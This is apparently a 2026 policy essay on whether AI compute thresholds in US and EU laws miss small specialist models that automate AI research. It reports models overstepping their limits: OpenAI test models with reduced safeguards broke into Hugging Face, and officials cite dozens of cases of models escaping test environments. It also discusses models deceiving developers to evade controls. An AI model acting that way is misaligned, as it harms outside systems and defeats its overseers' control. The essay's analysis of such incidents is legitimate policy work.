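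None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The July bill was sent to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. The administration has nevertheless begun to supervise developers without a new statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, it already in effect requires approval before release, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

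### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the models went beyond the weaknesses the test was meant to measure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

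SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom had vetoed, called the omission a mistake.

A weakness of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident is that it does not easily cover a break-in at another company that injures nobody and does limited damage. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of the size described above. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

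This weakness does not depend on compute, since even a model trained with 10^27 operations could break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition, so any loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable within 72 hours. If the example model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, its developer would still have no duty to report the incident under either text, because both count only incidents that involve frontier models.

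General law can still apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Bonta had already subpoenaed the company, CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A lawsuit after the event can punish a developer for poor safeguards, but it doesn't give officials advance information about what a research model can do.

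In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Governor Newsom had a group of experts advise on changes, and the state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations and cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

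The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment. The standards would cover more companies than SB 53's category of frontier developers, who qualify only by training a general model with more than 10^26 operations. If the legislature adopted the recommendation as announced, a company would have some duties even if its only model was small or specialised. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency.

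Two other recommendations concern AI research directly. One would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The example model works under human direction, so it would not meet that description. The other calls for transparency about automated AI research and development. That could apply to the example model, because it covers what a company uses AI to do, regardless of the model's size.

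These are recommendations, not law. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature to implement them, starting in January.

### Testing the example model

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same definition of a foundation model, so the example model can go through both at once.

It is hard to say whether its training data is "broad", and neither text defines the word. The dataset is large and includes scientific papers, which cover many subjects. But it comes from only a few kinds of source, which the company chose for one purpose.

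The model is probably "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". It can write most kinds of software and read scientific papers, and it could do much more with some fine-tuning.

The difficult condition is that the developer must have designed the model "for generality of output". The company designed its model only for machine-learning research. A regulator could plausibly argue that the condition is about output, and that a model able to produce any text or program has general output even if its purpose is narrow, but the company's reading of "designed" is more natural. A foundation model must meet all three conditions, so the example model is probably not one, in which case its compute is irrelevant.

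The example model is probably not a foundation model in the US, but it is probably general-purpose in the EU because the Commission looks mainly at what a model can do.

The order of the tests matters more for larger specialists. Suppose the company trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times as much, on the same kinds of data and for the same purpose. The successor would be well above the American threshold and might be among the best AI researchers in the world, but the company could still argue that the model is not a foundation model. It could make the same argument if the compute threshold were lower. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover the successor because the bill's only test is compute.

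A company could lose this argument if it made its research model by fine-tuning its own flagship. Both texts count the compute used for the original training run as well as later modifications, so if the flagship was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the research version would start above the threshold. The research version would also have learned from the flagship's broad data, and brief specialised training would not obviously stop it being a foundation model.

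The rules are less clear for a company that adapts someone else's model. Both American texts count the original run and the modifications that "the developer" makes, but do not specify whether the same developer must have done both. On a literal reading, a small company could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's frontier model on a few chips. The EU avoids this result with its one-third rule, but neither American text has an equivalent in its definitions. An adaptation of Llama 3.1 405B would not raise the issue, because even with all of the example model's compute added, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the American threshold.

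### What could still reach its developer

Neither text imposes any duties on the company if the example model is its only large training project. If the company also has a frontier model, the company is a frontier developer, and some of its duties could indirectly involve the example model.

The most useful provision is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers risks from a developer's "development" of a frontier model as well as its use. If the example model writes much of the training code for the next flagship and staff check little of it, a mistake in that code could make the flagship harder to control. A proper assessment of the flagship would therefore have to consider how the company used the example model. But the company makes the initial assessment and might not look that far back.

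Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have less freedom to leave this out. Its independent verifier could demand access to any records, staff or systems reasonably necessary to assess the company's safety practices, and would have to report any material limit on that access. A verifier who asked how the company trained its flagship model would probably learn about the example model. But the verifier would be assessing risks from frontier models, so it might pay little attention to a research model that only sped up development.

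The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension of a frontier model's development if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such an order could halt the flagship's training, including the example model's work on it. It could not stop the company from using the example model to design the next training run, unless that work also counted as developing the suspended model.

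Whistleblowers may be a more practical source of information. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. "Activities" is broad enough to include research with a smaller model, although the danger must still come from a frontier model. An engineer who saw the example model writing unchecked code for the flagship could meet these conditions, but would have a weaker case if their only concern was that the company was moving too fast.

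## The case for a compute line, and for setting it high

The example model falls below both of the main thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. People who defend compute thresholds accept that the thresholds miss some models, but argue that regulators need an easy way to decide which models to examine, and that training compute is the best measure available. Some of them add that a lower line would burden many companies for little gain in safety.

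### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the most detailed defence of a compute line. They would use training compute only to select which models get a closer look. A developer whose model crossed the line would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop any precautions it had taken.

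Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early. Developers can estimate training compute before the model exists, so the EU can ask for notification that early, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is trained or count its users until it is released. Outsiders can also check compute, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data.

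For the example model, a cloud provider could confirm that a thousand H100s ran for 58 days, but could not tell whether they had trained a research specialist or a small chatbot.

The connection between compute and danger is looser, and Heim and Koessler break it into three links. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, a relationship researchers have measured in scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk. Each link has exceptions. Some abilities have got worse with scale, at least for a while, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", which is why they would not use it to choose safeguards.

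Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but training with less compute and the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress that regulators can handle by updating the threshold.

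Staff at the Institute for Law & AI reached similar conclusions in comments they made, in a personal capacity, on a draft report about frontier AI policy for California's governor. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call compute an excellent initial filter and recommend pairing it with capability tests. In response to the objection that newer models gain much of their ability from inference compute, they write that more inference compute does improve results, but that the model with more training compute still tends to do better at any fixed amount of inference compute.

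Post-training is a harder problem for the filter. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe that stage and because developers would otherwise have to recalculate for every fine-tuned version. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. The example model used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, so such improvements could make it equivalent to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of that range is above the European line.

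They answer that larger models benefit from the same improvements, so a small model is unlikely to overtake one trained with far more compute. They also suggest that regulators could set the line about ten times lower as a buffer against future improvements. This answer works well for a law aimed at whichever models are most capable. It is weaker if the concern is that a model can do a particular job, such as running machine-learning experiments, because a small model can become good enough to do that job even while larger ones stay ahead of it.

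### Protecting small developers

A compute threshold also spares companies that can't afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, using a low rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour.

Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* centres on this point. It appeared soon after Governor Newsom had questioned whether California should regulate models by their cost and compute or by their actual risks. To measure actual risks, someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model to find the dangerous ones. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford this, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

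Transformer proposes a line that rises over time. Regulators would set it just above the compute used for the current generation of leading models, so that only the next generation had to be tested for dangerous abilities. If the tests found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the line again. Only a handful of the largest developers would have to comply.

This is a safety argument for a high line as well as an economic one, but it relies on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer considers this likely because the leading language models had consistently used the most training compute. The essay acknowledges that some smaller models outperform larger ones, and that dangerous abilities may later spread to smaller models as algorithms improve. It does not settle how regulators should respond if that happens.

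### The exception for specialised models

Weil and colleagues acknowledge "some exceptions amongst specialized models" to the rule that bigger is better. They would still keep compute as the first filter, but they want regulators to be able to update what a law covers. To stop a regulator from extending its powers too far, they suggest that the law state the purpose of any update. One sample clause would limit updates to models that substantially increase a particular risk or are "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain".

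Under that wording, a regulator could extend the law to the example model if it were the best in the world at machine-learning research, even though it is mediocre at everything else. SB 53 gives no regulator this power, and the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether excelling in one area is enough.

Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with some of the dangerous models that use little compute. They also consider separate compute thresholds for particular fields, but only where compute is a good guide to risk and the threshold would cover few enough developers to be practical.

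Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biology meets either condition. The abilities of specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, depend heavily on data quality. These tools also need roughly 100 times less compute than general models, which means many developers could build one. Heim and Koessler think a threshold might make more sense for language models trained on biological data, although there is little research on how those models scale.

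Since the example model is a language model, compute may be a better guide to its abilities than it is for a protein tool. The number of developers is the bigger obstacle. The computing for the example model would cost about $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, and $4.2 million at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Reaching a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for research models would cost half as much. Thousands of companies could afford that, though few may want a model that only does AI research.

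### Anthropic's draft bill and David Sacks

In October 2026, the compute threshold became part of a dispute over a federal bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had sent a confidential draft to several congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That matches the EU's threshold and is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

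Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put into legislative language a policy framework the company had published in June. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, combines two tests. A model must have used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

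The framework lists automated AI research as one of four catastrophic risks, because it could make biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control more likely or more severe. The example model would still fall outside the framework, because its training compute is only a fifth of the threshold. If its developer also had a model above the threshold and met the money test, the company would have to publish regular reports on its overall risks. Readers could reasonably expect those reports to discuss how the company used the smaller model.

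David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. In his view, compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms and independent developers, while well-funded laboratories could absorb them and gain an advantage.

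The objection is much stronger if the final bill has no money test. With the test from the June framework, a startup with little revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties, however large its model was. It might still come under the rules later, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually", but only once it was spending or earning a great deal. Without the test, the compute line would cover smaller companies each year as chips improved. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $2 million in 2028.

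Sacks's comparison with the frontier also has some force. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and described a line that also covered models from 10^24 as "a very cautious approach". If leading models now use about 10^27, a line at 10^25 is similarly cautious. Heim and Koessler thought such a choice could be justified if society was adapting too slowly to what AI could do. The example model's training compute is 1/500 of 10^27 FLOP, so Sacks's objection would apply more strongly to a general line low enough to include it.

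Safety advocates disliked the draft for other reasons. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because the outside evaluators of developers would not need a licence and could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to be imminent and as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

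A bill can therefore have a low compute line and still be lenient. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher line. On that principle, a line at 10^25 is easier to defend if it triggers notification and testing than if it triggers a requirement for a licence to release the model.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. One advantage of liability is that it need not depend on compute, and Heim and Koessler agree that it shouldn't. But liability would do little about the example model, because the company never sells it and faster AI research doesn't by itself injure anyone who could sue. If a later product caused harm, its developer might be liable, but the case would come only after the harm, as with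 California's suit against OpenAI.

### How many models a fixed line would cover

The burden of a threshold depends on how many models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number through 2028, using the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Kumar and Manning start with the total computation available for AI. One estimate is that it grows 3.4-fold a year, while the historical trend in training compute suggests 6.3-fold. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces a median of about 4.1. They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

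Kumar and Manning then divide this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest took about 9%. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues. They also have to guess how much of each year's training compute goes to the single largest model, and allow anything from about 5% to 50%. If the share is small, many developers can train models near the frontier, so more models fall above a given line. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

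The table gives the median number of released models above each line and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results. The totals are cumulative.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

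The number of models crossing each threshold grows every year. Raising the European threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would bring relief for only about two years, because the median estimate for the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is about the same as that for 10^25 at the end of 2026.

The forecast fits the early counts fairly well. For the end of 2024, the method gives 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had recorded 24. By April 2025, Epoch estimated that about 30 models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that dozens more models would soon cross the European line. This is also consistent with the forecast, in which the median rises by 32 during that year, but it is a much looser check than a count.

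These are numbers of models, and the number of regulated companies would be smaller because one developer can release several. Some of the models are available only in China, and others may not count as general-purpose because they make only images or video. But the database leaves out models that are not notable, and companies that modify large models might have duties of their own. The EU's AI Office could still have a heavy workload. If its evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, the median forecast for 2028 would mean between four and five models per person.

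Lowering the threshold would quickly increase the number of models covered. At the end of 2023, the database contained four models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. A general threshold of 10^24, low enough to include the example model, would have covered nearly five times as many models as the European threshold of 10^25. The true ratio was probably higher, because the database is more likely to omit small models than large ones.

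Kumar and Manning also consider a line that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. In their median forecast, this line would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, and the number would stay roughly constant through 2028. If the largest model has used 10^27 FLOP, the line would be at 10^26, the same threshold the American laws already use.

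Raising the line as the largest training runs grow keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it also widens the gap between the line and small specialist models. The example model was trained with one-fiftieth of 10^26 operations. If the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a line that starts at 10^26 and rises with them would be about 800 times the model's training compute in two years, even if the model were still just as useful for research.

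### What the case assumes about narrow research models

Missing a few models matters less if the most capable systems are still the largest. In that case, for a danger such as help with biological weapons, a compute threshold catches the most dangerous models first. An AI research model is different because the main concern is the models it helps build. Defenders of a high threshold can reply that those later models will probably be large enough to cross it, and that developers will have to test them then.

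Regulators could have less time to prepare for each new model. Suppose a company would normally need 12 months to develop its next flagship model. If the example model sped up development by 10%, the flagship would arrive about one month early, which would hardly justify regulating thousands of small models. If it doubled the pace, the flagship would arrive six months early, when officials might still be preparing for the previous one.

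So the case for a high line depends on narrow research models being weak or adding little. They may be weak because good research depends on broad knowledge and judgement that only large training runs produce. In that case, the company would do better to use its flagship for research, which the law may already cover. The evidence that Heim and Koessler, and Weil and colleagues, rely on supports this view, but it comes mostly from general models. A developer that leaves medicine, law and conversation out of training might save a lot of compute without losing much research ability.

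Alternatively, a specialist could be very good at its task and still add little. It might write code and kernels quickly while the company still had to wait for experiments to finish, more chips to arrive or staff to decide what to try next. Lowering the line would then give officials hardly any extra warning.

If neither assumption is true, the high line misses a model that matters. Sacks's complaint about startups would still be valid, because most models that a lower general line would cover have nothing to do with AI research.

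## The case that the line misses the models that matter

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that the most worrying models will always be the ones trained with the most compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, sets two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters of chips, which governments can monitor, and any model a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Most critics expect some small models to be dangerous.

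### Compute, capability and risk

The best-known criticism comes from Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the same month. Cohere has an interest in the question because its models could one day cross a threshold, but both documents rely mainly on other groups' published research.

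Hooker argues that developers can get more ability from the same compute by improving the data, training methods or architecture. Removing duplicates and low-value text lets them train on less data without losing performance. Distillation, instruction fine-tuning and access to tools make a model more useful while adding little or no training compute. A new architecture can change the relationship between compute and ability altogether, as convolutional networks did for images and transformers did for language, so a threshold set beforehand might become irrelevant.

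As evidence, Hooker uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Over two years, the best average score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Some small models also beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

But this comparison uses parameters, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B has about 4% of Falcon's parameters but took about 19% of the compute. A fivefold reduction is still significant, because the European threshold is five times the example model's training compute.

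Compute is an even weaker guide to the capabilities of specialised models. Notable models for biology and images have generally used far less compute than the largest language models, and code models also tend to need less. Hooker adds that when developers make a model much larger, it improves most on rare features of its training data. Developers of a specialised model can choose data in which those features are common, which may be one reason such models can be smaller. But Hooker notes that code generation, unlike many other abilities, has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Compute may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a research model programs, though perhaps not to how good its judgement is.

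Cohere's primer also distinguishes capability from risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same power might run a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. The example model's training compute is the same whether the company uses it to tidy old scripts or to write training code for the next flagship, though the difference in use matters a great deal.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they say are only a first filter. That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since regulators can exempt those after a closer look. But the reply is weak against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody examines the models below the line.

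The criticism has continued as training methods have changed. Epoch AI points out that compute was a fairly reliable proxy when pre-training made up 90–99% of the total, and that distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning have since made it less reliable. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a theoretical model of diminishing returns to predict that the lead of very large models over cheaper ones will shrink. Hooker returned to the subject in a later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach discusses in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026). In 2026, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam also criticised standards based on training FLOP.

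These objections do not necessarily support a lower threshold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that limiting access to computing power tightly enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many ordinary uses, such as spam filtering, call-centre transcription and object recognition for self-driving cars.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would score each year's models on several measures and examine the top 5–10%, possibly ranking general and specialised models separately. The example model would rank low on general ability but might rank near the top among specialised models. However, Hooker's ranking covers released models, and this company never releases its model, so regulators would also need a rule requiring companies to report internal models.

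### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom raised the problem of specialised models when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The letter gives no example of such a model and cites no evidence that one was likely.

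Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Rules based on those factors could easily miss the example model too, because it works on code and experiment logs inside one company, whose staff make the important decisions.

At about the same time, Newsom asked three experts from universities and the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. Three months after the report came out, Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves out the smaller, specialised models he had warned about.

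### The AlphaFold precedent

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a strong precedent in biology for a specialist model that leads its field with little compute. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, the protein's building blocks. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, one of a series of blind tests in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

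*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations. The example model used more than twenty times as many. Sastry and colleagues see promise in governing AI through compute, but the limitations they list include dangerous specialized models that need little of it.

Some AI research resembles protein-structure prediction in having a clear target. Software can check that a kernel gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. A training recipe is also easy to score if the aim is a lower error on a fixed test. A specialist model could plausibly become very good at such work without much training compute.

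Much of the rest has no clear target. CASP gave every team the same questions, with correct answers that the organisers could check against. There is no such answer for which experiment to run next, and a team may not know for months whether it chose well. Even in biology, an accurate protein structure leaves much of the science undone. A protein's function generally depends on how it interacts with other molecules, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

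The data is different too. AlphaFold 2 took little compute to train partly because other scientists had already done the experiments that produced its data. It learned from a public collection of protein structures, which by then covered about 100,000 different proteins. Working out a single structure can take months or years. DeepMind then had a trained version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and used the most confident predictions as extra training data.

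AI research has no comparable public record of experiments and their results. A company that ran 100,000 experiments at 10^20 FLOP each to create one would use 10^25 FLOP, five times the example model's training compute. A large developer already has years of logs from its own research, so it could build a specialist with much less compute than a newcomer.

DeepMind's researchers also knew a lot about what a correct answer must look like. They designed the network around facts of geometry, such as the limits that two sides of a triangle place on the third. Good research has no similar set of rules, and the example model is an ordinary language model.

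Protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, are a closer match for a research specialist than AlphaFold 2 is. According to Epoch AI, the leading ones use about ten times as much training compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and scale seems to help them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train and beat smaller models on most tests. A research specialist would therefore probably need more training compute than AlphaFold 2 did, although even xTrimoPGLM-100B is far below the European threshold for systemic risk.

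xTrimoPGLM-100B did exceed the special threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, by a factor of six. Hooker saw no clear sign that it posed more risk than earlier models and suggested that the threshold may have been too low. Regulators could have similar trouble choosing a figure for research models.

### Many narrow tools instead of one model

A company might be able to automate AI research without any single model that has all of a researcher's skills. Eric Drexler made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He was responding to the common idea that very advanced AI would be a single general agent that pursues goals across many areas and improves itself.

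Drexler observes that people already divide research into tasks, such as proposing a design, preparing data, training a model and testing it. Each task has a limited purpose and budget, so a system that performs one does not need to understand or control the whole project. Developers can automate the tasks one by one. Some of these automated services help build better ones, which speeds up progress even though no system redesigns itself. People can still choose the goals and check the results.

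Dividing the work this way could make a compute threshold even less effective. Suppose the company replaced the example model with five specialists, one for each stage of AI research, and trained each with 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would still be 2 × 10^24, but each model would be at one twenty-fifth of the European threshold. The specialist that only rewrote kernels might also be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hooker noted in 2024 that no official guidance explained whether a threshold applied to each model in a system or to all of them together. The current European and American rules generally apply to each model separately.

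However, Drexler's argument is about general agents and does not show that the services would need little training compute. A service that performs a narrow task can still need broad knowledge, as in Drexler's example of machine translation, so it might run on a very large model.

Drexler also wrote before language models became good at programming. Since then, developers have automated much of their research by building scaffolds around general models. They could have trained a separate specialist for each task, so their choice is some evidence that breadth helps, or at least that specialists have not been worth the effort.

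### The argument in four premises

The argument that compute thresholds miss important narrow research models has four premises:

1. Developers can train useful research skill into a small model, meaning one trained with little compute.
2. The model's training compute, counted as the law counts it, is below the legal thresholds.
3. Using the model would speed up AI R&D enough to matter.
4. No other rule would cover the model or the way its developer uses it.

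All four have to be true of the same model. A small tool for rewriting kernels could be useful, unregulated and trainable with little compute, yet save too little time to matter. A model that doubled the pace of research would matter a lot, but training it might exceed the compute thresholds. Combining the tool's low training compute with the more capable model's large effect would be a mistake.

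The argument can also be less likely to hold than any one of its premises. Someone who thought each of the four premises 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument a probability of about 41%. The probability could be lower still, because a model that speeds up research more is also likely to need more compute.

Premise 1 would be false if small specialists did well only on problems like those they had trained on. A fair test would use unfamiliar research problems and give small and large models the same tools and inference budget. The results would count against the premise if the specialists failed at most of the work, or became useful only after developers added a wide range of unrelated subjects to their training. A higher score for a larger model would not be enough to refute the premise, because the small one only has to be useful.

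Premise 2 depends on how much compute a successful specialist takes to train, once regulators include everything the law counts. Its developer might have generated huge amounts of private training data, or started from weights that had already taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If every successful specialist depended on something like this, the premise would fail. The result could differ between jurisdictions, since a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the European threshold but below the American one.

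Premise 3 would fail if a company with the specialist finished its next flagship hardly any sooner than it would have with its other tools alone. If staff already use a large general model for the same work, the specialist adds only what it does better, faster or more cheaply. Evidence that engineers write code faster would not be enough to prove the premise, because the company might still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. How much acceleration is "enough" depends on how much warning governments need.

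Premise 4 is about the law, so legislators could make it false. In the EU, the Commission could do so without new legislation by designating such a model for its research ability, provided that the Act covered the model. Elsewhere, it would take a rule that applied to the developer, or to automated research itself, regardless of the model's training compute. The premise is already weaker for a company that also has a frontier model, because some of that company's existing duties could indirectly apply to its research tools. If this premise alone failed, the compute threshold would still miss the model, but the omission would matter much less.

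## What small specialised models have done in machine-learning research

The argument that compute thresholds miss important models assumes that developers can train a small model to do useful research. Most of the evidence for this comes from machine-learning engineering, in which a model receives a dataset and has to build the best predictor it can. The model writes the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again. This work is mainly coding and running experiments, though the model also has to choose ideas and interpret results to a small extent.

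Most of the studies use MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people try to make the best predictions from the same data. The tasks include identifying plants from their leaves and birds from recordings. A submission earns a gold, silver or bronze medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entries. Many studies run only the 22 easiest tasks, called MLE-bench Lite. Each of these tasks is worth 4.5 percentage points, so a small gap between two models means little.

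### Training a separate model for each task

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, set out to beat a much larger model with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model that has 3 billion parameters. They chose 12 MLE-bench tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. For each task, the training repeats four steps:

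1. The model reads the task and writes a plan and a complete program.
2. A sandbox runs the program, which trains a predictor and makes predictions for the test data.
3. Grading software scores the predictions, and that score is the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring programs become more likely.

About half the time, the model tries to improve its previous program instead of starting again. Training for one task takes one to three days on eight A100 chips.

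This basic procedure unintentionally favours fast programs. Many programs run in parallel, and the model learns from each result as it arrives. If the model proposes two kinds of program equally often, and one takes 10 seconds to run while the other takes 10 minutes, the fast kind returns about 60 results for every one from the slow kind. The fast kind therefore influences the model far more, even if the slow programs predict better. On one text-classification task, the model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64.

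To correct this, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang multiply each update by the time the program took to run. A program that takes twice as long returns half as many results, but each result gets twice the weight, so the two effects cancel. With the correction, the model also tried gradient boosting, a slower method that scored higher, though it still drifted towards fast programs over time.

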